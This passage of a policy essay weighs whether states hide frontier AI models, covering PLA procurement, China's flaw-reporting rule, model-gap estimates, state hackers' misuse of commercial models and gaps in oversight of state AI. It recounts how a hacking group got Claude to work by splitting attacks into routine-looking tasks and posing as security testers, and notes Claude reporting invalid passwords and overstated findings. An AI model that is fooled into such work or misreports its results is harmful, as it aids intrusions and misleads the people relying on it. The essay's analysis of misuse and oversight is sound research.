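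Foreign data centers offer another way around the shortage. ChinaTalk doubted that Chinese labs could use them for large training runs because sending data over long distances causes delays. That objection is weak if the whole run takes place at one foreign site. A front company could rent such a site, but the state would have to trust the site's foreign owner with the finished weights.

### What the military buys

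The People's Liberation Army (PLA) publishes many of its purchase notices, which show it using private companies' models. In *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, McFaul and Bresnick reviewed thousands of AI-related notices from three years. Units asked for models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and iFlytek to translate documents, analyze flight paths, produce propaganda and coordinate groups of unmanned vehicles. In March 2025, a unit in Anhui province asked for a cyber range that worked with DeepSeek and other large models and could carry out "intelligent penetration".

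The PLA seems to favor DeepSeek. Reuters found it in a dozen PLA tenders from 2025 and Alibaba's Qwen in only one (Taipei Times, 2025). The state arms maker Norinco also unveiled a military vehicle using DeepSeek that year.

Some of these requests are small. In May 2025 a PLA research laboratory asked for sixteen H100s to study radar and infrared signatures with DeepSeek-70B and Qwen-32B. Sixteen chips are enough to run or fine-tune such models, but far too few to train a competitive one. DeepSeek-70B was probably the version that DeepSeek had built on Meta's Llama.

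In a June 2024 paper, a group that included members of the PLA's Academy of Military Science described ChatBIT, a model they made by training an early 13-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama on about 100,000 records of military dialogue. They reported that it outperformed some models roughly 90% as capable as GPT-4. Meta's license banned military use, but Meta could not enforce the ban once the weights were public. The project shows that an army can cheaply get a useful specialized model, and also that some PLA researchers in 2024 were starting from a small foreign model more than a year old.

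State organizations still dominate Chinese military AI overall. CSET's *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* examined 2,857 contract awards from 2023 and 2024 and found that state-owned companies and research institutions with long-standing military ties led the field. But Cheung and Lau found that private firms won most of the contracts for tools using DeepSeek. 100 Trust, a private company and one of the biggest winners, may work on classified projects and builds its systems mainly on Huawei chips. The PLA's traditional suppliers evidently had no language model that made DeepSeek unnecessary.

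Some PLA experts were unimpressed with it. Researchers at an artillery academy reported that one version sometimes assigned targets too aggressively, and other institutes complained of unstable response times and tests with too few examples. These are ordinary problems with deploying a commercial product, and an army with a better secret model would have less reason to work through them.

However, the notices cannot rule out such a model, because a secret program would not advertise on a public platform and an ordinary unit might never hear of it. McFaul and Bresnick said only that, to their knowledge, companies, not the government, were developing China's most capable models.

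### The rule on newly found flaws

The Chinese state has one important advantage in hacking that does not require a frontier model. Since September 2021, companies that make or sell network products in China have had to report security flaws in their products to the industry ministry within two days of learning of them. The report must cover the affected versions and the flaw's technical characteristics. Researchers may not publish details of a flaw before a fix is available unless officials agree, and they may not give unpublished flaws to foreign organizations other than the product's maker.

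So the government can learn of flaws before most of the people who need to defend against them. In 2023 Dakota Cary and Kristin Del Rosso of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, traced how the ministry shares these reports with other bodies, including one run by the Ministry of State Security. Microsoft suggested in 2022 that the rule had probably contributed to Chinese hackers' growing use of previously unknown flaws. That is plausible, but Microsoft did not link any particular attack to a mandatory report.

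Officials take the rule seriously. In late 2021 an engineer at Alibaba Cloud found Log4Shell, a severe flaw in free software that runs on millions of servers, and reported it to the foundation that maintains the software. The industry ministry then suspended a partnership with Alibaba Cloud for six months because the company had not promptly told the government about the flaw.

These are not zero-days in the strict sense, because the maker already knows about them. An agency has to attack before the maker releases a fix and users install it. Each flaw is therefore useful for a much shorter time than the Equation Group's best ones, but new reports keep replacing the old. The average number available is

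reports per year × average days before a fix ÷ 365

Suppose companies report 1,000 useful flaws a year and release a fix 58 days after each report. The government would know of about 159 unfixed flaws at any time. If AI tripled the number of flaws companies found but didn't speed up repairs, the government would know of about 477. The state would benefit from every Chinese company's use of AI to find flaws without running a model itself.

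Chinese groups have also turned limited information into working attacks, as Buckeye did with captured American tools. An agency with a steady supply of reports on software flaws could use DeepSeek or Kimi to help write exploits.

### The gap between Chinese and American models

Estimates of how far Chinese models trail American ones fell sharply during 2026. In April, the US government's AI testing center tested DeepSeek V4 Pro on nine sets of tasks, some of them unpublished, and concluded that it performed about as well as GPT-5, which was released eight months earlier (CAISI, 2026). On the tests DeepSeek chose, it was only about two months behind American models. This difference is a good reason to trust private tests more, since a developer can't train on them or pick the ones where its model does best.

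In July, CAISI (2026) found that Z.ai's GLM-5.2 matched an American model from December 2025 overall and one from February 2026 in hacking. The same month, Moonshot announced Kimi K3, and Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) argued that the American lead might have collapsed. By early December, Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) put the newer Kimi K3.1 Pro about three months behind on a public index that combines many tests.

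| Chinese model | Estimated lag | Source |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | About 8 months | CAISI |
| GLM-5.2, June 2026 | About 6 months overall, 4 in hacking | CAISI |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, November 2026 | 64 days when its weights came out, 93 days by December 3 | Raschka |

These figures use different tests, so they exaggerate how smoothly the gap closed. Axios reported that David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, put the gap at six to nine months in June. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state newspaper China Daily, gave a performance gap of around 3%, but a small difference in scores can take months to close. On Raschka's index, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337 and the best American model scored 368, an 8% gap that corresponded to three months.

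Kimi K3 did worse in hacking, where *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found it well below the frontier. It scored 32.2% on a test of writing exploits, against an average of 76.2% for the leading American models, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. It never gained full control of a target in 41 tasks, while the American models did so in 20. By December, Kimi K3.1 Pro had matched the June version of Mythos on three of AISI's cyber ranges, which would mean a lag of about five months.

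### Could China have a hidden lead?

All these estimates compare released models, so they could miss a stronger model that China has kept private. Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, told Axios' *Behind the Curtain* that the Chinese might well "have things privately that are really, really good". He thought it arrogant to assume that Americans must have the best models. He is right that nationality isn't evidence of who has the best models, and the OceanLight supercomputer is a precedent for China leading without announcing it.

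But American labs hold models back too. The real gap between the two countries' best models is

gap between public models + time American labs hold theirs back − time China holds its own back

With a public gap of three months and an American delay of three months, China would need a hidden model six months ahead of Kimi K3.1 Pro to match the United States. A company might hide such a model by delaying its release, and the state could order it to do so. Delaying would be a strange choice for Moonshot, which published Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights within two weeks of announcing the model and needs customers to notice its best work.

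A separate state model would also have to overcome the chip shortage, either without the staff who built Kimi or DeepSeek or with their secret help. A breakthrough in efficiency could make this possible. But Chinese companies are the most likely to find one, since having fewer chips gives them a strong incentive to look, and DeepSeek became famous for getting strong results from limited computing power. They have also usually published their methods.

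A secret Chinese lead is much more plausible in hacking operations than in general models. The state has reports of software flaws, stolen data and experienced hackers, and it can combine these with a downloadable model without much computing power. But Chinese operators have used Anthropic's Claude for hacking, which suggests that some of them had no equally good state model available.

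## What a state's use of commercial models reveals about its own

A state's hackers might use a company's model because they have nothing better. They might instead be contractors whom the state does not trust with its best model, or a unit that is saving that model for a harder target. The details of each case can make these explanations more or less likely.

### The GTG-1002 campaign

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic detected an espionage operation by a group that it named GTG-1002 and described as sponsored by the Chinese state. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the group targeted about 30 organizations and got into a handful of them. The targets included large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The group used Claude Code, a version of Claude that can run commands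 on a computer.

The hackers built software that divided each attack into small tasks and assigned them to several copies of Claude. Each task looked like routine technical work, and the hackers claimed to work for security firms that were testing their clients' defenses. Claude then scanned networks, wrote exploits, tried stolen passwords and sorted stolen data. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding a flaw and building an attack, and a person then spent two to ten minutes reviewing the results and approving the attack. People also chose the targets and decided what to steal.

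Claude sometimes reported passwords that did not work or presented public information as an important discovery, so the hackers had to check its claims. They relied mostly on open-source hacking tools, and their own software mainly connected these tools to Claude.

Anthropic named no victims and published no technical indicators, such as the addresses of the attackers' servers, so outsiders could not check its account. AI CERTs, a training company, noted that some researchers urged caution because of "limited independent validation". The evidence for blaming China is not public either. MITRE, an American nonprofit that catalogs hacking groups, describes the group more cautiously as "likely China nexus", and Anthropic later wrote of a "suspected" state-sponsored campaign.

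The basic story is probably right, because Anthropic could read what the hackers asked Claude to do. The 80% to 90% figure is less certain, because Anthropic inferred it from the speed and volume of activity. Even if Claude did that much of the work, it may not have made as large a share of the important decisions. In its annual security report, Microsoft (2026) described the same campaign more modestly, as a case in which AI assisted.

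### What the companies saw in 2026

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes a Russian operation that reveals more about state capabilities. Anthropic calls the group GTG-20006 and says its findings are consistent with public reporting that links the group to Midnight Blizzard, which the American and British governments attribute to Russia's foreign intelligence service. The group targeted more than 20 organizations, mainly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe, including military intelligence bodies, embassies and drone manufacturers. It stole the development kit for a drone's vision system and spent several days taking it apart.

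The group's AI agents checked whether security products had detected its malware and, if so, rewrote and rebuilt it until it went undetected. The hackers also broke into companies that run hotel Wi-Fi and redirected guests to servers that delivered malware. Microsoft had described this method in July, which gives Anthropic's account some outside support that the GTG-1002 report lacked.

Other cases in the report involved much more junior people. GTG-10007 was a group of Chinese speakers, probably in Changsha, that targeted about fifty organizations. Two of its members were undergraduates, and one was applying for an offensive hacking job at a Chinese security company. In a single month, one of the group's automated searches produced more than a dozen possible zero-days in network equipment.

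Google saw state groups use its Gemini models for narrower tasks. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (May 2026) reports that the North Korean group APT45 sent thousands of repetitive prompts to analyze known flaws and check exploits for them. The Chinese group APT27 used Gemini to speed up work on a program probably meant to manage a network of relay devices, which would hide where its attacks came from.

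OpenAI's cases mostly concern propaganda. In February, OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) described a Chinese influence operator who used more than one company's model. In October, OpenAI banned accounts behind a Russian campaign in Latin America. The operators had used ChatGPT mainly to write reports to an unknown superior, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026).

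These cases are unusual, and Anthropic said it had picked its most notable and novel ones. In March, Microsoft's *AI as tradecraft* (2026) reported that attackers were experimenting with AI agents but not yet using them at scale, partly because the agents were unreliable. In November, Microsoft still found little AI-orchestrated activity, and people directed most complex intrusions.

The hackers in Anthropic's September report also used its weaker models, Haiku, Sonnet and Opus. Anthropic found no malicious hacking with its best models, Fable and Mythos, which have stronger safeguards. A state with a secret model better than Mythos would be giving up even more capability by letting its hackers use Opus.

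### Putting numbers on the inference

A likelihood ratio shows how much any of this should change someone's mind. It is the chance of seeing some evidence if a claim is true, divided by the chance of seeing it if the claim is false. Here the claim is that a state has a secret model better than the commercial one its hackers used, and the evidence is that they used the commercial one:

new odds = old odds × P(use if secret model) ÷ P(use if no secret model)

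Suppose an observer thinks there is a 10% chance, or odds of 1 to 9, that a state has a secret model better than the commercial one. She thinks the state's hackers would be 90% likely to use the commercial model if the state had nothing better, and 50% likely if it did. If she then learns that they use the commercial model, she multiplies her odds by 50/90. The new odds are 5 to 81, a probability of about 6%.

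The same calculation is easier to follow with 1,000 imaginary states. A hundred of them have a secret model better than the commercial one, and hackers from 50 of these use the commercial one anyway. Of the 900 states without a secret model, 810 have hackers who use the commercial one. That makes 860 states whose hackers use the commercial model, and only 50 of them, or 5.8%, have a secret model.

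Now suppose the operation was a top priority, so a state with a better model would almost certainly have used it. If such a state had only a 10% chance of using the commercial model instead, 10 of the 100 states with a better model remain, alongside the 810 without one. The probability that the state has a better model falls to 10 ÷ 820, or about 1%.

The difference between 50% and 10% can come entirely from who has access. Assume that hackers with access to the secret model would still use the commercial one 10% of the time, and that hackers without access would use it 90% of the time, like those whose state has no secret model. If half of the state's hackers have access, the overall chance is

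0.5 × 90% + 0.5 × 10% = 50%

| Who used the commercial model | Chance they lack access to a secret model | Chance of this use if one exists | Belief afterwards, starting from 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| A contractor | 95% | 86% | 9.6% |
| A typical state hacker | 50% | 50% | 5.8% |
| An elite unit on a top priority | 0% | 10% | 1.2% |

These inputs are guesses, and the starting belief matters as much as the evidence. An observer who started at 50% would still be at 36% after the typical case and 10% after the top-priority one. The 90% may also be too high for China, whose hackers could have used a domestic model such as DeepSeek. If they would have chosen Claude only 60% of the time without a secret model, the typical case would lower a 10% belief to 8.5%.

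Not every new report is independent evidence, either. Three independent typical cases would lower belief from 10% to 1.9%. But if a state keeps its best model in one small compartment, everyone outside it will use something else, so ten reports about outsiders provide little more evidence than one.

Some hackers working for a large state will almost certainly use commercial models even if the state has a better one. Suppose the state has 100 hacking teams, and each independently has a 5% chance of using Claude. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 99.4%. Knowing only that somebody in the Chinese government used Claude is therefore almost no evidence that China lacks a better model.

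### Contractors and local offices

Governments hire outside companies for much of their surveillance and hacking, and these companies don't automatically get access to secret tools. A contractor's account is likely to contain sales brochures, bids and work for several clients. Anthropic found that the user behind GTG-14010 used Claude to track and recruit Uyghurs in Syria, and also to draft bids to supply surveillance platforms to Chinese government clients. Anthropic judged with low confidence that he was a contractor for Chinese state security. It was more confident that a contractor was behind GTG-14022, which produced briefings about dissidents for officials.

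The students in GTG-10007 are even weaker evidence about what the state owns. Their automated searches covered foreign governments, but their hands-on intrusions targeted only victims in China, which would be odd for a foreign intelligence service. They might have been building a portfolio to get hired.

State employees can also lack access to their state's secret models. One local Chinese state security bureau used Claude to write daily briefings about overseas dissidents, then wrote an internal manual on how to do it. The bureau evidently had no Chinese state model that it preferred for this work. But a secret model for attacking foreign networks would not normally go to a local office that summarizes news, so the manual is better evidence of what ordinary offices have than of the best that Beijing has.

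A better test is the case of a researcher linked to the PLA's Academy of Military Sciences, who used Claude to build about 16 software modules for planning how to jam radars and suppress air defenses. Midway through, he changed the default scenario to 12 targets in Taiwan. He connected the finished software to another model, which he ran on an internal network. If that model had been better at programming than Claude, he would have had little reason to describe his work to an American company. He probably used the internal model for privacy rather than quality. There could still have been a more secret model that he was not allowed to use.

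### Convenience and cost

A commercial model is often easier to use. A secret model on a classified network may not be able to reach the internet, which hackers need for their attacks, and getting approval to use it could take longer than the task. If states use commercial models for convenience, most of the logged work should be routine and not very sensitive, such as translation, formatting and reports to superiors. The Russian propagandists' use of ChatGPT for office work fits this well, so it reveals little about what models Russia has.

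Even a rich state with its own large model might use commercial ones to save chips. Running a large model takes chips, which China has too few of, and the tasks a hacker sends to Claude run on someone else's. The state might then reserve its own model for a few users. The commercial provider's logs would then contain large volumes of repetitive work that doesn't need the best model, like APT45's thousands of prompts.

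Google Threat Intelligence Group also found Chinese groups trying to get commercial models cheaply. One tried to use a script that opened premium accounts and cancelled them immediately. Another used software that pooled Gemini, Claude and OpenAI accounts so that several people could share the cost. An intelligence service can easily afford subscriptions, so trying to save money on them usually points to contractors. But throwaway accounts also make users harder to identify, and Google thought the groups wanted both the savings and the anonymity.

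### Deniability

Victims may find it harder to blame a particular government for an attack that uses public tools and a commercial model, because anyone could have carried it out. A state that used a commercial model to hide its role would also use false identities and rented servers, and would avoid distinctive malware. GTG-1002 mostly fits this pattern, because it used the same free tools as many criminals, but GTG-20006 used its own family of custom programs, which investigators can recognize.

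But deniability alone is a weak explanation. The hackers may hide their identity from the victim, but the AI company can read their instructions, including the names of targets they haven't attacked yet. Anthropic warned affected organizations and told the authorities about GTG-1002 within days. A state that cared most about deniability could run an open-weight model on its own machines, which would hide its identity from the victim just as well and leave no record with a foreign company.

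### Saving the best model for hard targets

States hold back their best hacking tools, as the Equation Group seems to have done with its hard-drive implant. A state might likewise hold back a secret model and give its hackers Claude for routine break-ins.

This explanation works less well for models than for exploits. A victim who captures an exploit can copy it, but a model that stays on the attacker's servers exposes only the commands it sends. The attacker can use it many times without revealing it, although unusually clever methods might arouse suspicion. Scarce computing power is a better reason to ration the model.

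If a state were rationing a better model, its hackers would probably use commercial models on easy targets but not on important ones. GTG-20006 used Claude against Ukrainian officials and military drone makers, who must be among Russia's highest intelligence priorities during the war. GTG-1002 is harder to interpret because, although its targets included major companies and government agencies, Anthropic found signs that it passed its access on to other teams, which may have had better tools.

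### Testing and deception

A state with a better model would still want to know what American models can do. To find out, it would repeat the same task, compare several models, probe what each one refuses to do and attack its own computers. Some of GTG-10007's work looked like this, since it tested its exploits on laboratory copies of security products. But the group also broke into real companies, and GTG-1002 stole real data, so testing the models could have been at most a side benefit.

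A state might also use a commercial model to train its own. Distillation trains a model to imitate a stronger one, so a state that distills Claude into its own model is probably behind Claude in at least some abilities. Its model could still be better overall if the state only wants to copy one particular skill.

Finally, a state could use Claude intending to be caught, so that Anthropic would conclude the state had nothing better. This is hard to disprove, because a good deception would look exactly like ordinary use. But a state staging a decoy should want to sacrifice little, so we should expect it to choose unimportant targets, use tools it is willing to lose, and be just careless enough to ensure that somebody notices.

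The GTG-20006 operation would have been a very damaging decoy for the group running it. Anthropic published details of its malware and servers, identified the people and industries it was spying on, and banned its accounts. GTG-1002 lost less, but it had to trick Claude into cooperating and put up with made-up results. A group with a better model that never refused an order could have avoided all this, so these drawbacks make the use of Claude stronger evidence that the groups had no such model.

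### Why silence is weak evidence

If a state's use of commercial models counts against its having a secret one, a lack of reported use should count in favor, but only slightly. Suppose the AI companies detect and report a fifth of all such use. With the same figures as before, a state with a secret model would have a 10% chance of appearing in their reports (0.2 × 50%), and a state without one an 18% chance (0.2 × 90%). The chances of no report are therefore 90% and 82%. An observer who initially thinks a state is 10% likely to have a secret model should raise that estimate only to 10.9% if she sees no report.

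A report is equally strong evidence even if some use goes undetected, provided detection is equally likely in both cases. The ratio of 10 to 18 is the same as 50 to 90, so a report still lowers the probability to 5.8%.

When AI companies see no sign of state hackers, the usual reason is that a hacker who runs an open-weight model on his own computers leaves no record with any AI company. Anthropic encountered this limit in Mali, where a consultant used Claude to write a surveillance platform for the state intelligence service. The platform monitored about 25 million SIM cards on all three national phone networks and used locally run models to write dossiers on individuals. Banning the consultant's account stopped him from programming with Claude but did not affect the finished system. If he had also used a local model to write the code, Anthropic would never have known about the project.

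A state that hides its work by running a downloaded model has to use a less capable one. Microsoft estimated that open-weight models were about seven months behind closed ones at orchestrating attacks. Many agencies would accept that lag to keep their targets' names from an American company, so a state that disappears from the reports has more likely switched to a downloaded model than built a better one.

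Investigators sometimes find signs of AI use without the AI company's logs. Google Threat Intelligence Group examined a criminal group's zero-day exploit and was highly confident that a model had helped make it. The code had textbook formatting, an invented severity score and many explanatory comments, which a careful state would delete. Google did not think the model was Gemini, but it did not identify another.

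An unusually skillful attack is weak evidence of a secret model. Anthropic concluded that an operation's sophistication no longer reliably shows who is behind it, because one person with a commercial model can now do work that used to require a team. This also makes it harder to attribute an attack to a state.

The companies' misuse reports are almost useless for judging the United States' own models. The companies publish them to expose people who break their rules, whereas American agencies have contracts and special versions of the commercial models. An NSA hacker who used one of these versions as agreed would not appear in a misuse report, whatever models the agency had of its own.

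### The observations that would reveal most

An observation is most informative about whether a state has a better secret model if it would be much more common in one case than in the other, even if it is unlikely in both. The observations below are ranked by how much they should change the view of someone who starts with a 10% belief that the state has such a model. The percentages are illustrative guesses.

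| Observation | Chance if the state has a better model | Chance if it has none | Belief afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investigators recover an unknown model that beats the best commercial ones | 1% | 0.01% | 92% |
| An elite unit uses a commercial model for the hardest part of a top-priority operation | 10% | 90% | 1.2% |
| A state takes large risks to keep its access to a commercial model | 20% | 80% | 2.7% |
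| A state steals or distills a company's model | 20% | 60% | 3.6% |
| No company reports any use | 90% | 82% | 10.9% |
| A contractor uses a commercial model | 86% | 90% | 9.6% |

Nobody has publicly reported recovering a model like the one in the top row. Investigators would be very unlikely to find one, since a large model would normally stay on the state's own servers. A defector or a leaked document is a more likely source of evidence.

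GTG-20006 is the closest known example of an elite unit using a commercial model on important targets. If Anthropic has correctly linked it to Midnight Blizzard, Russia probably had no better model available for building malware and running intrusions in 2026. The NSA's efforts to keep Mythos belong in the third row.

GTG-1002 falls between an elite unit and a typical state hacker. If a state with a better model would have run such an operation with Claude 30% of the time, the probability that China had a secret, better model would fall from 10% to 3.6%. This estimate covers only hacking in September 2025. China could have built a better model since then, or already had one for another purpose, such as breaking codes. The teams that took over GTG-1002's access to the hacked networks presumably did the long-term spying, so their choice of model would reveal more, but Anthropic could see only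 what happened on Claude.

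## What a hidden state lead would do to rules aimed at labs

Most AI safety rules apply to companies, so an agency that built a frontier model for its own use could usually keep it secret without breaking any of them. If that model were better than the labs' models, regulators would not be testing the best system.

### How the rules work through companies

The labs wrote some of the rules themselves. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have each published a safety framework that commits the company to test its models for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, and to add safeguards when a model reaches a set threshold. Outside evaluators check some of this work, but they usually need the lab's permission to access a model.

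The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is voluntary too. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed it on September 29, 2026. "Super intelligence" is the president's preferred name for AI in general, according to Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) in *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*. The accord covers internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to Mascellino (2026) in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarized its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". Earlier that month, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation and other organizations had told the Senate that voluntary commitments reach only as far as companies allow (ARI, 2026).

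The EU AI Act requires companies that offer the most capable general-purpose models in Europe to assess serious risks and report serious incidents. California's SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. It requires the largest developers to publish safety frameworks and send state officials summaries of the risks from models they use internally. New York has passed a similar law, the RAISE Act.

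Congress is considering three bills, SAFE AI, MONITOR and FRONTIER. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). MONITOR would also require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model.

### Which rules leave out national security

Several rules explicitly exclude military or intelligence work, and others leave it out by applying only to companies or services offered to the public. A European treaty on AI and human rights, China's 2023 rules on generative AI, and the White House budget office's AI rules for federal agencies each leave out such work in one of these ways.

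| Rule | What it leaves out | Provision |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes | Article 2(3) |
| Council of Europe AI convention | National defence; members may also leave out activities that protect national security | Articles 3(4) and 3(2) |
| California's SB 53 | "Lawful activity of the federal government", as a source of catastrophic risk | Business and Professions Code, section 22757.11 |
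| US budget office memorandum M-25-21 | AI that forms part of a national security system | Scope section |
| China's generative AI measures | AI that an organization develops or uses without offering it to the public | Article 2 |
| White House accord | Everything the government does itself | No exemption needed, because only companies made commitments |

The European exemption covers a version of a model that a company adapts only for a spy agency, but a model that the company sells to both banks and armies stays under the Act. California's exemption matters less, because states generally cannot regulate federal agencies without Congress's consent. The bills before Congress could in principle cover an agency's own model, but a regulator in the Commerce Department would need explicit power to inspect other departments' secrets.

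American agencies have rules of their own. The White House memorandum of June 2026 requires national security AI to be reliable and controllable, and directs officials to write a separate policy for governing it. It also calls for a classified annex and for standard testing methods that may be secret. Outsiders therefore can't judge how strict the rules are. The agencies that build or buy the systems also help write the tests. The privacy group EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) accuses the administration of paying "lip service" to civil liberties.

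### The argument and its premises

People who worry about a hidden lead can argue as follows:

1. AI safety rules apply to companies and not to secret state programs.
2. A state program has a more capable model than any company.
3. Therefore nobody outside the state tests the most dangerous system, forecasts based on public models are late, and rival states are racing against something they cannot see.

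The first premise is mostly true, as the exemptions show, but states still depend on companies that can be regulated. In May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements with eight AI companies to put their technology on its classified networks, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026). If a law requires a lab to test its model before anyone uses it, the test also covers the model an agency later adapts. Governments can also impose reporting duties on chip sellers and cloud companies.

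This reply has limits, because an agency may train the model further on secret data, remove its refusals and connect it to private exploits, and the lab's earlier tests would not cover the result. The lab may also lose the ability to intervene, since the June memorandum tells agencies to ensure that companies need the government's approval to disable or change a system the military depends on. A lab that discovered a dangerous flaw could warn the agency but could not withdraw the model on its own.

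The second premise is probably false for general models. Vinh Nguyen, formerly the NSA's chief responsible AI officer, would have been well placed to know of a better state model. In *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, he and Horowitz describe the government as a customer for technology it "did not design, cannot replicate, and cannot easily walk away from". A former official could be protecting a secret, but this account fits the chip shortage and the NSA's efforts to keep Mythos.

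However, a slightly older, less capable model with no safeguards and a stock of working exploits could do more damage than a lab's newest model under strong controls. The argument about testing therefore still holds in a weaker form even if the labs are ahead.

If a state model were secretly six months ahead, forecasts based on public tests would be six months late in predicting when any system could first do a given task. If the length of cyber tasks that models can complete doubles every 4.7 months, as AISI estimated, the state model could handle tasks about 2^(6/4.7), or 2.4, times as long as the best public model could. The error would grow if the state was also improving faster. Labs certainly cause the same problem already by holding models back before release, and a three-month delay hides a difference in task length of a factor of about 1.6.

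The claim about rivals depends least on the second premise, because governments can race to catch up with a rival they wrongly believe is ahead. In the late 1950s, many American officials feared a "missile gap" and expected the Soviet Union to have hundreds of long-range missiles within a few years. In 1961, American intelligence concluded, partly from Corona satellite photographs, that the Soviet Union had at most 25. The United States still went on to deploy 1,000 Minuteman missiles.

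### The NSA's private review of unreleased models

The US government may already control the labs more tightly than its published rules suggest. In a December 2026 article, VandeHei described the NSA's checks on unreleased models and compared them to "a secret regulatory regime". The agency occasionally slows a model's release, and the administration has rejected or pulled back several models. VandeHei found it unclear why officials kept this quiet.

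He did not name the models or the legal basis for stopping them. His account has some support. Hashim and colleagues independently describe MONITOR's licensing system as formalizing what the administration already does. The government had also shown in June that it could restrict a model a company had already launched, when it put export controls on Mythos 5.

His report is hard to reconcile with the executive order that set up the testing program, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). Section 3(b) of the order describes a voluntary framework, and section 3(c) says that nothing in the section authorizes mandatory licensing or preclearance. Officials could still use other powers, such as export controls, or make clear to a company with large government contracts what they would like it to do. In June, the law firm Ropes & Gray warned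 in *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) that companies that declined to take part could face informal pressure, and that a voluntary framework could become an expected standard.

Secret oversight of a lab is different from a secret lead over it. If the NSA examines a lab's unreleased model, it learns what the lab can do and narrows its lag, but the lab built the model and still knows it better. Oversight can, however, give the agency a lead over everyone else. If the NSA receives a model one month before its planned release, and the government then delays the release by five months, the agency has a six-month lead over the public, provided it can use the model during that time. Five of those months come from the government's own delay.

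This is also a conflict of interest. A model that is good at breaking into computers is dangerous for the public to have, and the NSA benefits from having it exclusively. The agency may be right to object to a release, but outsiders cannot tell whether it objected to protect the public or to keep its own advantage. The government makes a similar choice when deciding whether to disclose a software flaw, but that process at least has a published charter.

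The NSA's review lacks most of the usual checks on a regulator. Its criteria are classified, so the public cannot comment on them and a developer may not know in advance whether they cover its model. The executive order requires no report to Congress. A company could also struggle to challenge a decision in court. Judges normally review only final government actions, and a request that a company "voluntarily" accepts may not count as one. In August, the NSA's deputy director did not say which companies were taking part, according to the news site Government Executive.

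Secrecy around the program had already caused complaints. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported in early August that the White House had completed the testing framework. The White House did not publish it. Lawmakers called the administration's approach "ad-hoc", according to *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026). In September, 28 groups as different as Americans for Prosperity and Public Citizen asked the president to release the framework. *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (ARI, 2026) accepts that some details may have to stay secret but asks for the standards, requirements and structure. It adds that smaller and open-source developers are at a disadvantage if only the largest labs know the rules.

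Some of this secrecy may be justified. If the government announced that it had blocked a model for being able to defeat a particular kind of encryption, China would learn what to look for. But the government could publish how many models it reviewed, how many it delayed, and for how long, without revealing why. It already publishes yearly counts of secret surveillance orders.

### Legislatures and inspectors general

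Congress has the clearest right to ask about a secret American program. By law, the president must keep the intelligence committees "fully and currently informed" of intelligence activities. But the Pentagon can exempt its most sensitive programs from normal reporting and tell only the leaders of the relevant committees about them.

Members of Congress who learn of a secret program may not be able to judge it. In 2003 Senator Jay Rockefeller wrote to Vice President Dick Cheney that he was not a technician or a lawyer, and that he could not properly evaluate the NSA's secret surveillance program because the rules stopped him from consulting his staff. A senator told about a secret training method would have the same difficulty. Congress could reduce it by giving the committees a few cleared AI experts of their own.

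Inspectors general, who investigate agencies from within, have more time and better access to records. But to protect vital national security interests, the director of national intelligence can stop an investigation by the intelligence community's inspector general. The director must then explain the decision to the intelligence committees. The president can also remove inspectors general, as President Trump did with the Pentagon's and more than a dozen others in January 2025.

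This kind of oversight would work fairly well against a large program that needed money from Congress, but poorly against a small one hidden in a bigger budget. During the Second World War, Senator Harry Truman, who was leading an investigation into military waste, asked about a plant in Washington state that was secretly making plutonium. He stopped when the secretary of war asked him to. Congress would get better answers if it required agency heads to state in writing each year the largest AI training run they had paid for. An official could still lie, but would risk prosecution, and fewer officials could excuse not disclosing a program by saying nobody had asked.

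### Inspecting chips and data centers

Inspectors could also look for the hardware. Yonadav Shavit, in *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), proposed that AI chips occasionally store a fingerprint of the weights they are working on. Inspectors could then test a sample of chips to learn whether they had taken part in a large undeclared training run. If 1% of a country's registered chips had done so, a random sample of 300 would include at least one of them with probability

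1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95%

A sample of a few hundred chips would therefore be enough, however many the country owned. But inspectors can only sample chips they know about. A state that wanted to hide a program would keep the program's chips off the register, and outside counts are too uncertain to show that any were missing.

Cloud companies could report customers who rent enough chips for a frontier training run. This would probably catch a foreign agency using a front company. It would work much less well against the cloud company's own government, which could exempt government contracts from the rule or order the company to keep quiet. Satellites and power records can reveal a very large site, but not who is using it or why. If an agency could train a frontier model with a hundredth of the usual computing power, inspectors would have little to find.

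### Treaties between rivals

The United States and China could agree to limit certain training runs and let inspectors check compliance. Such a treaty would have to cover military and intelligence programs, which the European treaty leaves out, because each side would worry about those most.

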